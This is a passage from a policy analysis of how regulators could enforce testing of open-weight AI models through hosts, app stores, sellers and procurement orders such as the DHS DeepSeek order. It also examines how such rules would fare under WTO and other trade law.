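Once reviewers decide that a model needs more tests before it is sold, the regulator has to give that order to someone who will obey it. Customs officers can't stop a download, but a model that many people use usually depends on companies inside the covered market. A library stores the files, a cloud company runs them, an app store lists the product, and a firm sells it to customers that may include government agencies and banks. In the worked chain, Lab A and Firm B are outside the regulator's jurisdiction, so it can give the order only to Firm C, its cloud host, and any store that lists the app.

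### Libraries, hosts and app stores

Most open-weight models pass through a few libraries. The largest, owned by the American company Hugging Face, holds more than two million models. Its staff can see who uploaded a model, which parent the uploader declared, and the weights themselves. They could run an ancestry test on each upload and label the descendants of a listed model, which would expose Firm B's renaming if Firm B used the library. However, at the 2 percent false-match rate that Cisco's benchmark implies, checking two million models against a single parent would wrongly flag about 40,000.

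A library can remove a model but not the copies people already have. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, after people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Models can also spread without a library. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's first Llama model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server, and the French company Mistral used the same network to publish its first model. Library staff also can't tell whether a downloaded model will serve one student or all of DoorDash's customers.

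Cloud companies know more about use, but how much depends on what they sell. Some choose the models and charge for access, so they hold the weights and can count the traffic. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A regulator might therefore learn more from a few such providers than from hundreds of their customers. Other cloud companies only rent out machines. They know who the customer is and how many chips it uses, but they would have to search its disks to learn which model it runs, and customers expect them not to. Neither kind of company can tell a regulator about a firm that owns its servers or buys access from a reseller abroad.

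A host that faced a large fine for every banned model it missed, and nothing for wrongly dropping a legal one, would probably drop every model from a developer it didn't recognise. A fairer rule would make a host liable only after the regulator had named the model or the customer.

App stores can act quickly. Under the American law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, stores faced fines of up to $5,000 for each user who could still get it. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was around $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app as the law took effect in January 2025. They restored it less than a month later, after the Justice Department assured them that it would not enforce the law. People who had already installed the app kept it throughout.

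A store knows who is selling an app, but the model usually runs on a server that the store never sees. The store could ask developers to declare their base model, but they might not answer truthfully. In 2021 a Washington Post columnist checked some of the privacy labels that developers write for Apple's store and found many of them false. Removing an app also removes everything else it does, so taking down Airbnb's app because of its assistant would stop people from booking rooms through it. The store's rule would not affect a company that sells through a website.

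### Sellers and regulated buyers

Enforcement is most useful against the company that sells the finished product, because that company can change what customers get. It can hand over its weights and logs, run tests, add filters or switch to another model. The main weakness, as with the EU's rules, is that there are too many sellers for a small regulator to check, and some don't know that a supplier renamed the model they use.

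In banking, insurance and medicine, supervisors already inspect companies and can withdraw their licences. American bank supervisors told banks in 2011 to keep an inventory of the models they use, including those from vendors. Since January 2025 the EU has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Supervisors could add the base model to either record with little extra work, but the EU register would also have to be extended beyond contracts to cover models like Qwen, which a bank can download without signing one. This supervision would cover a bank's loan assistant but not a travel company's help desk.

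| Enforcement point | What it could do about the worked chain | How the chain could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model library | Label Firm B's upload as a descendant of Lab A's model | Firm B sends the files directly to Firm C |
| Cloud host | Confirm which weights it serves for Firm C, and stop on a regulator's order | Firm C rents bare machines or buys its own |
| App store | Identify Firm C and remove the app | Firm C sells through a website |
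| Firm C | Provide weights and records, then test and repair the model | Firm C doesn't know about Lab A, or lies |
| Government buyer | Refuse the app until Firm C shows test results | Firm C sells to everyone else |
| Bank supervisor | Make banks ask Firm C for its base model and tests | Firm C has no banks as customers |

### The American order on DeepSeek

Governments have mostly started with their own computers and purchases, where they need no new power over private companies. Several American states restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its becoming widely known in January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one executive order that barred its use on state devices and state-run wireless networks. A network filter can block traffic to DeepSeek's servers, but it would not detect a downloaded copy running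 on a laptop.

The federal government's order goes further. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It leaves out national security systems, which a law passed in December 2025 had already addressed, and it is separate from the procurement clause that GSA wrote for AI contracts.

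The wording on third parties appears to cover derivatives. A DeepSeek model that a contractor fine-tuned and sold to an agency under another name would clearly count. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B would probably count too, because Nvidia built it on a DeepSeek model. A model that was only trained on DeepSeek's answers is harder to classify, because the word "implementations" is vague. By contrast, a Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* defines the banned product as DeepSeek's application, or a successor from its parent High Flyer. Under that definition, a renamed fine-tune from anyone else would be legal.

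Locally hosted copies are probably covered as well. Much of DHS's reasoning concerns data that DeepSeek's own service sends to China, and that part does not apply to a copy on an agency's server. But DHS also warned that "the models themselves may contain malware", a risk that would exist wherever the weights were hosted.

Finding these products will be the hard part. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that third-party implementations are difficult to track and that private computers are unaffected. Agencies will depend heavily on contractors. The law firm PilieroMazza describes contractors' duties in *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, about an earlier order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. Contractors may not supply or use a product covered by a FASCSA order in performing their contracts, and they must keep checking a government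 website for new orders. An article in the National Law Review complained that the Acronis order left contractors guessing what counted as prohibited "use".

The order covers only DeepSeek, which limits what it can do for safety. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, and the order doesn't affect that. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants Congress to pass his No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would bar federal systems from using any model from a foreign adversary, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Neither measure would affect an untested model from a country that the United States considers friendly.

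### Disclosure, pressure and a wider ban

Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had both discussed the plan for website notices about Chinese models. Officials wanted to avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

A disclosure rule acts on the seller and is easy to write, but its effect depends on the seller having a reputation to lose. Airbnb responded to the story by stressing that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", which suggests it would feel the pressure. Firm C, whose brand is unknown, might not feel it. Customers also wouldn't learn from the notice whether anyone had tested the model.

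Some people would rather create uncertainty than write rules. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, urging the government to have every agency "issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has reason to choose the most damaging quotations, but Ball posted this publicly. Vague pressure seems a poor tool for safety. It deters careful companies with lawyers more than careless ones, and it leaves a foreign lab with no way to satisfy the regulator.

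Talk of an outright ban peaked in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Techdirt's *open weights*, a critical commentary by Mike Masnick, describes an open letter against restrictions that Nvidia organised. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic, which says it opposes a ban, did not sign. The administration has so far avoided formal punishment, and it held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List to avoid inflaming relations with Beijing, according to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Listing DeepSeek would have restricted what Americans may export to it, but would not by itself have stopped anyone from downloading its weights.

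In *Where the Weight Lies*, published in the law and security publication Lawfare, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A complete ban would require libraries to delete the listed models and block uploads of them under other names, hosts to stop serving them, and companies to remove them from products. Somebody would also have to decide whether to prosecute a student who kept a copy. Each step is harder to enforce than the last and affects people who pose less risk. Khawam (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

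The First Amendment is another obstacle in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights have a weaker claim to protection, since nobody can read them that way. The TikTok law is also a weak precedent for a ban. The Supreme Court upheld it because the app could send data to China, but a model running on an American server need not send any. A rule against selling untested AI products would probably be safer in court than a rule against publishing or possessing model weights.

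### Rules that depend on who the user is

In June 2026 the US government required an export licence for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The restriction was meant for only some users, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

An ordinary account records an email address, a payment method and a rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Location is not always enough, because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If one user in twenty needed a licence, a company would have to check all twenty users' documents to find that one. Anthropic attributed its February distillation cases to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and people willing to create those could presumably also get past document checks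 with false papers.

A rule of origin should therefore depend on facts about the model and its seller. Firm C can check its own server once to find out which weights it runs for all its customers. Lab A's licence has the same defect as the export requirement, because it depends on where each user is, and Lab A checks nobody. Where a rule must separate users by location, the regulator should accept a business customer's registered address and allow enough time to build the checks. A few weeks' notice might have kept the American models running for most people.

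### Control before release

The covered market's regulators can act only after Lab A has published its weights. Lab A's own government could act earlier, while there is still only one copy to control. China, the main source of capable open-weight models, is considering doing so.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan that Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, presented in May at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Under the plan, developers would only have to file paperwork for basic open models. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. Technology that bears on national security would stay closed, or open only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes barring the release of any weights that could help make biological or chemical weapons. None of this is law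 yet, but the commerce ministry has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

The ministry took a more concrete step on October 16, 2026, when it published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through an API, the connection through which customers send requests to a hosted model. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the controls are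 routine management of technology trade and aimed at no particular country.

If China treated publishing weights as an export and blocked it for its best models, foreigners could use those models only as hosted services. A covered market could then enforce its rules more easily, since a lab that sells access has a name, customers and revenue to protect. But users' data would go to servers the lab controls, and buyers could no longer test and repair the weights themselves. The Chinese government also has strong reasons to want open releases to continue. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help it offset a shortage of computing power, give domestic chipmakers models to design for, and win influence in developing countries. Safety regimes elsewhere shouldn't rely on China's controls, which serve China's security and would leave earlier releases in circulation.

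### How much use a rule has to reach

Critics of enforcement raise three valid objections that no design can fully resolve. Nobody can recall private copies. Companies that honestly disclose their base model pay for tests that others may avoid by hiding theirs. Cheap models also benefit their users.

The last of these is a much stronger argument against a ban than against a testing rule. Suppose a company would spend $1 million a year running an open-weight model and $3 million on a proprietary one. A ban would cost it $2 million a year. A rule that lets it keep the model after a $50,000 evaluation would cost it a fortieth as much in the first year, and less if other companies share the evaluation.

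To protect customers, a regime needs to reach the services that most of them use, which is much easier than finding every private copy of a model. A thousand hobbyists would each need 80 conversations a day to match the 80,000 that Airbnb's assistant handles, and the hobbyists, unlike Airbnb's guests, chose their model knowingly.

Hardware requirements also concentrate use. Just loading Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them continuously costs about $175,000 a year. An enthusiast willing to wait could use slower machines, but serving thousands of customers takes a budget and usually a cloud contract, both of which leave records. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to deploy the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. He has an interest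 in saying so because his employer publishes such models, but the hardware costs support his claim.

No one has directly measured how use divides between large services and private copies. The three most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in October were all Chinese, which shows that a lot of traffic passes through identifiable companies, but the marketplace's data can't include what people run at home. Smaller models also weaken the argument for enforcing the rule through large services. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models now run on a personal device.

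The argument also fails for deliberate misuse like the South Korean bank breaches, because the harm doesn't depend on the number of conversations. One attacker with a private copy can do more damage than a million ordinary users. Hedlin cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by only four to seven months.

### Penalties, notice and models already in use

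A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company saves by cheating. Suppose Firm C saves $200,000 by skipping the tests. If the regulator catches one cheat in twenty, the fine has to exceed $4 million. If reports from hosts and libraries raise that to one in four, the fine only has to exceed $800,000. Better information therefore lets a government use smaller fines, which matters because a regulator will hesitate to impose a fine that would bankrupt a small company. Sellers that report their own mistakes early should pay much less, or honest companies will have a reason not to look for mistakes.

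Publishing a sensible rule late can make it ineffective. The DeepSeek order carries a release date of July 24, 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also records the delay. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. Counted from July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the public, including most contractors, could read the text. Agencies that needed an exception would have depended on suppliers who may not have known they had anything to report.

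The timetable for models already in use should reflect how long they take to replace, which for DoorDash ranged from almost no time to six months. A regulator could apply the rule to new products immediately and give existing ones six months. The cut-off for existing products should be the day the government announces the rule, because using the day it takes effect would give companies months to install untested models and claim the longer deadline.

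During those six months, customers would still be using an untested model. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor network traffic and add logging until they had removed DeepSeek. Those measures could reveal data leaving the network, but not whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Firm C could measure its app's refusal rate within days and put a filter in front of the model while it arranged a full evaluation. If it did neither after a warning, the regulator could order its host to stop serving the model. That would protect customers in the covered market even if Lab A and Firm B had never responded to the regulator.

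## Making the rule compatible with trade law

If a regulator orders a cloud host to stop serving Firm C's model, Firm C can challenge the order in the domestic courts, and the government of Lab A's or Firm B's country can complain that the rule behind the order breaks a trade agreement. Trade law treats a physical product, a hosted service and a downloaded file differently, so a drafter has to check the rule against several agreements.

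### Goods, services and downloads

A model built into a phone or a car is part of a good, so it falls under two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The second covers compulsory product rules and the tests that go with them. Such rules must not restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, and governments must consider accepting other countries' rules as equivalent.

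A model that runs on a foreign server is a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Each member must treat all foreign suppliers alike, but it has to give them market access and the same treatment as domestic firms only in the sectors it has listed. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) notes that many developing countries have promised little on services supplied across borders. The same testing rule could therefore breach one country's commitments and not another's.

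In 1998, WTO members asked both their goods council and their services council how to classify a download, and Jose reports that the question is still open. A careful drafter would therefore write a rule that satisfies both the goods and the services agreements.

Newer trade deals avoid the question by treating digital products as a separate category. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, bars discrimination against a "digital product" that was created in another member country or whose developer comes from one. If Firm B were Canadian, it could argue that its renamed model is a Canadian digital product, even though Lab A did nearly all the training. It is less clear whether free weights qualify, because the definition covers products made "for commercial sale or distribution".

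Firm C's app is a domestic product, but the GATT also covers internal rules that affect the use of imports. If Firm C had to pay for an extra evaluation only because its base model was foreign, Lab A's government could object that the rule discourages companies from using foreign models.

### Duties on electronic transmissions

From 1998, WTO members regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise lapsed in March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted about two years. The Office of the US Trade Representative blames those two countries in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without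 Decisions* reports that the promise had still not been renewed when an October meeting ended.

Sixty-seven WTO members have agreed to apply among themselves an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans such duties, though the United States insists that it is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Another group of 23 members has promised since May not to charge one another these duties. Several recent US bilateral deals also contain a permanent ban.

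The lapse matters little for a testing rule, because the promise concerned only duties. It would matter to a government that wanted to charge for undocumented models at the border, as the EU does for carbon, though a duty based on price would raise no money from models whose weights are free. The African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol makes duty-free treatment of digital products depend on rules of origin. Jose describes this as an early example for other regions.

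### Like products and exceptions

Under the GATT, a country must treat like products from different countries equally, and must treat imports no worse than like domestic products. WTO judges decide whether two products are alike by comparing their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and appeal to consumers. In a 2001 ruling on a French ban on asbestos, they accepted that a product's danger to health is relevant to this comparison.

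That ruling makes it easier to defend a rule about what a model does. A regulator could argue that a model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests is a different product from one that refuses 5 percent. A rule about how a developer behaved is harder to defend. If two models perform identically on every test, a panel would probably call them alike, even if only one of the developers protected staff who reported dangers. A government that admitted one and barred the other would have to rely on an exception to trade rules.

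The GATT makes exceptions for measures needed to protect public morals or human health. The GATS has similar exceptions and also lets governments enforce safety laws. A government has to show that the measure serves the aim and, in most cases, that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. It must also apply the measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. A panel could accept that untested models endanger health and still ask why testing the finished model wasn't enough.

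The closest precedent for a hosted model is a dispute over online gambling, in which Antigua complained that the United States had shut out its betting sites. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting also applied to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. An AI rule that exempted small domestic developers but not small foreign ones would have the same fault.

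The security exceptions allow more, but in fewer situations. They cover matters such as nuclear materials and arms, as well as war or other emergencies in international relations. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs. A government might invoke the emergency exception against a hostile state's models, but it would be much harder to use against an untested model from a friendly country.

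### Tuna and shrimp

In 1991 a GATT panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna, which the United States had imposed because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins. The panel reasoned that how boats caught the tuna did not affect tuna as a product. It also objected that Mexico could not know the limit on dolphin deaths in advance, because the limit depended on how many dolphins American boats killed in the same period. A safety rule that required foreign models to match the best domestic model's current score would have a similar flaw.

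Mexico later challenged the American "dolphin-safe" label and won in 2012, because the United States demanded much stricter proof for the waters where Mexico fished than for other oceans. The United States then changed the proof it required to match the danger to dolphins in each fishery, and the Appellate Body accepted the new rules in 2018. An AI regulator could similarly vary its tests by a model's size or abilities, whichever country it came from.

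In the shrimp case, the United States barred shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body agreed that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict imports, but ruled against how the United States had applied the ban. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used the right net.

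The United States kept the law but changed how it was applied. It accepted comparably effective programmes, improved the certification procedure and offered negotiations to the countries it had neglected. Malaysia challenged the revised application and lost in 2001. So a government can sometimes restrict imports because of how they were made abroad, provided that it accepts other ways of reaching the same result.

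The judges noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, which connected the United States to fishing elsewhere. A drafter would need a similar connection for duties about Lab A's conduct. That connection exists if poor safety practices make a model more dangerous to customers in the covered market, but it is weaker if the aim is to improve labour protection in Lab A's country.

### The carbon border dispute

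The EU's carbon border mechanism is the most prominent current attempt to charge imports based on how they were made abroad. Russia requested talks over it in May 2025, and the EU refused. *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) reports that the WTO set up a panel on September 25, 2026. Thailand and 17 other economies have reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to *'รัสเซีย'เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน'ยุโรป ' WTOสั่งสอบ'CBAM–ระบบ ETS'* (bangkokbiznews, 2026).

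Russia objects to how the EU calculates emissions, to its default values and to its certification and verification requirements, among other things (Squire Patton Boggs, *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns*). An AI regime would face the same complaints if it assumed the worst about undocumented models or accepted tests only from its own evaluators.

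The mechanism also lets an importer deduct a carbon price that the producer paid at home, but not the cost of other climate rules. Suppose the EU price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and two foreign mills each emit 2 tonnes per tonne of steel. One paid a carbon price of €30 a tonne at home, so its importer pays €100 per tonne of steel instead of €160. The other spent the same €60 per tonne of steel meeting an efficiency standard, but its importer still pays €160. The EU can defend this difference by arguing that a carbon price is easy to measure, and that the second mill's importer already pays less for any emissions the mill cut.

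If an AI regime admitted models only from countries with a licensing system, a country that relied on independent audits could raise the same objection. The shrimp rulings suggest that the test should be whether the audits achieve as much as the licences.

*The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* finds the mechanism broadly compatible with WTO law but recommends special treatment for the least developed countries. An AI rule might provide this by offering free evaluations to developers whose governments cannot afford a regulator.

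The panel may give little guidance to drafters of AI rules. Russia's claims rest on agreements about goods, which would not settle how trade law treats a hosted model. According to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU has effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia because of the war in Ukraine. The panel could therefore spend much of its time on the security exception.

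### Three drafts for the worked chain

A government that wanted to deal with Firm C's app could write the rule in three ways:

| Draft | What it says | What happens to Firm C |
|---|---|---|
| Country ban | Nobody may sell a model whose weights descend from a developer in Lab A's country | It must drop the model, however well it tests |
| Open testing rule | A model made outside the regime's duties needs the equivalent tests, which any seller or developer may arrange | It tests and repairs the model, then sells it |
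| Club | Models from countries with a recognised regime enter freely, and other models stay out | It must drop the model unless Lab A's country joins |

The country ban is the hardest to defend. It treats like products differently by origin, so a government would probably need the security exception. It would bar a thoroughly tested model from Lab A's country and admit an untested one from anywhere else, which makes it look arbitrary as a safety measure. Developers in Lab A's country would have no reason to test, since the ban would apply either way. The ban is also the most likely to provoke retaliation, which could include export restrictions by Lab A's country.

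India's bans on Chinese apps show that a ban can nonetheless last. India began imposing them in 2020, citing security, and WTO members were still discussing its measures on mobile apps as a trade concern in the first week of December 2026, according to the WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026).

The open testing rule is the most likely to survive a trade dispute, since it applies the same standard to every country and leaves a way to comply. The regulator would still have to accept competent foreign evaluators and avoid charging foreign models more. Retaliation is less likely because a government that retaliated would be defending its developers' right to sell untested models. Developers that earn money in the covered market have a reason to comply, but Lab A earns nothing there and would leave compliance to Firm C.

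A club's legality depends on how countries can join. WTO rules let governments recognise one another's standards for services if they give others a fair chance to join or to show that their own standards are as good. A club of allies with no published entry criteria would fail that test. Even an open club would repeat the problem in the WTO's shrimp case if it excluded a careful lab because its government hadn't joined. Letting such a lab qualify on its own through the open testing rule would make the club easier to defend but weaken the pressure on governments to join.

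### Would countries join a club?

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known argument for such clubs in 2015. Countries gain from others' emission cuts whether or not they make their own, so voluntary climate agreements tend to be weak. Nordhaus proposed that members agree on a carbon price and charge a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In simulations with 15 regions, a tariff of a few percent sustained a large club at a moderate carbon price, but much higher carbon prices were difficult to maintain.

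The tariff works because it applies to all goods. Suppose Lab A's country exports $500 billion of goods a year to a club of AI regulators. A 2 percent tariff would cost up to $10 billion a year, some of which the club's own consumers would pay. If the country's labs released 20 models a year and each cost $10 million to bring into compliance, joining would cost $200 million a year. If the club refused only models, and not other goods, it would put no such pressure on a country whose labs give their weights away.

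A general tariff would exceed the tariff limits that WTO members have promised each other. Nordhaus acknowledged this and proposed changing trade law. Critics point out that the simulations assume countries outside the club don't retaliate. A large economy could impose its own tariff on the club, and a small club might lose more than it gained. Except where dangers cross borders, countries also have less reason to join a club for AI, because each can keep untested products from its own customers without help.

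### Asking for source code

However a government words the rule, its regulator will want evidence, and some trade agreements limit what it may demand. Under the USMCA, a member country may not require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software owned by someone from another member country. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. The clause in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, is narrower because it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

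These clauses predate the debate about AI models, and how they apply isn't settled. Weights are probably not source code, but the programs labs use to train models are. A rule requiring every seller to hand over training code before launch could therefore break the USMCA if Firm B were Canadian, but one requiring only test results and a list of base models should not. When a fingerprint test flags a model, the regulator can open an investigation and ask for more information.

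### Who enforces trade law

The WTO cannot currently guarantee a final ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time in February 2026, and that it also appealed a ruling on its own tax credits to the empty body. Any government that loses before a panel can make the same kind of appeal, which leaves the ruling without binding force.

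Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body meeting, 24 October 2025* (2025) reports that the group has 58 members and accounts for close to 60 percent of world trade. The EU and China both belong, so China could obtain a binding ruling against a European AI rule. It could not force one on an American rule, because the United States is not in the group.

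Ignoring trade law is risky because governments can still retaliate. In a dispute over EU limits on biofuels made from palm oil, Indonesia won a panel ruling, and the EU missed the February 2026 deadline to comply. Indonesia then asked to suspend trade concessions worth $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion a year, in goods, services or intellectual property, according to the trade newsletter World Trade Scanner. The EU contested the request, which went to arbitrators. In July the European Parliament rejected the Commission's amended rule, which the EU had planned to use to comply.

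Retaliation favours large economies. After the gambling case, the WTO allowed Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, a negligible sum to the United States. The United States has obtained promises on digital trade from nine partners by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, without waiting for a WTO panel to rule. If the covered market were a small country and Lab A's country a large one, the small country might have to drop even a lawful testing rule.
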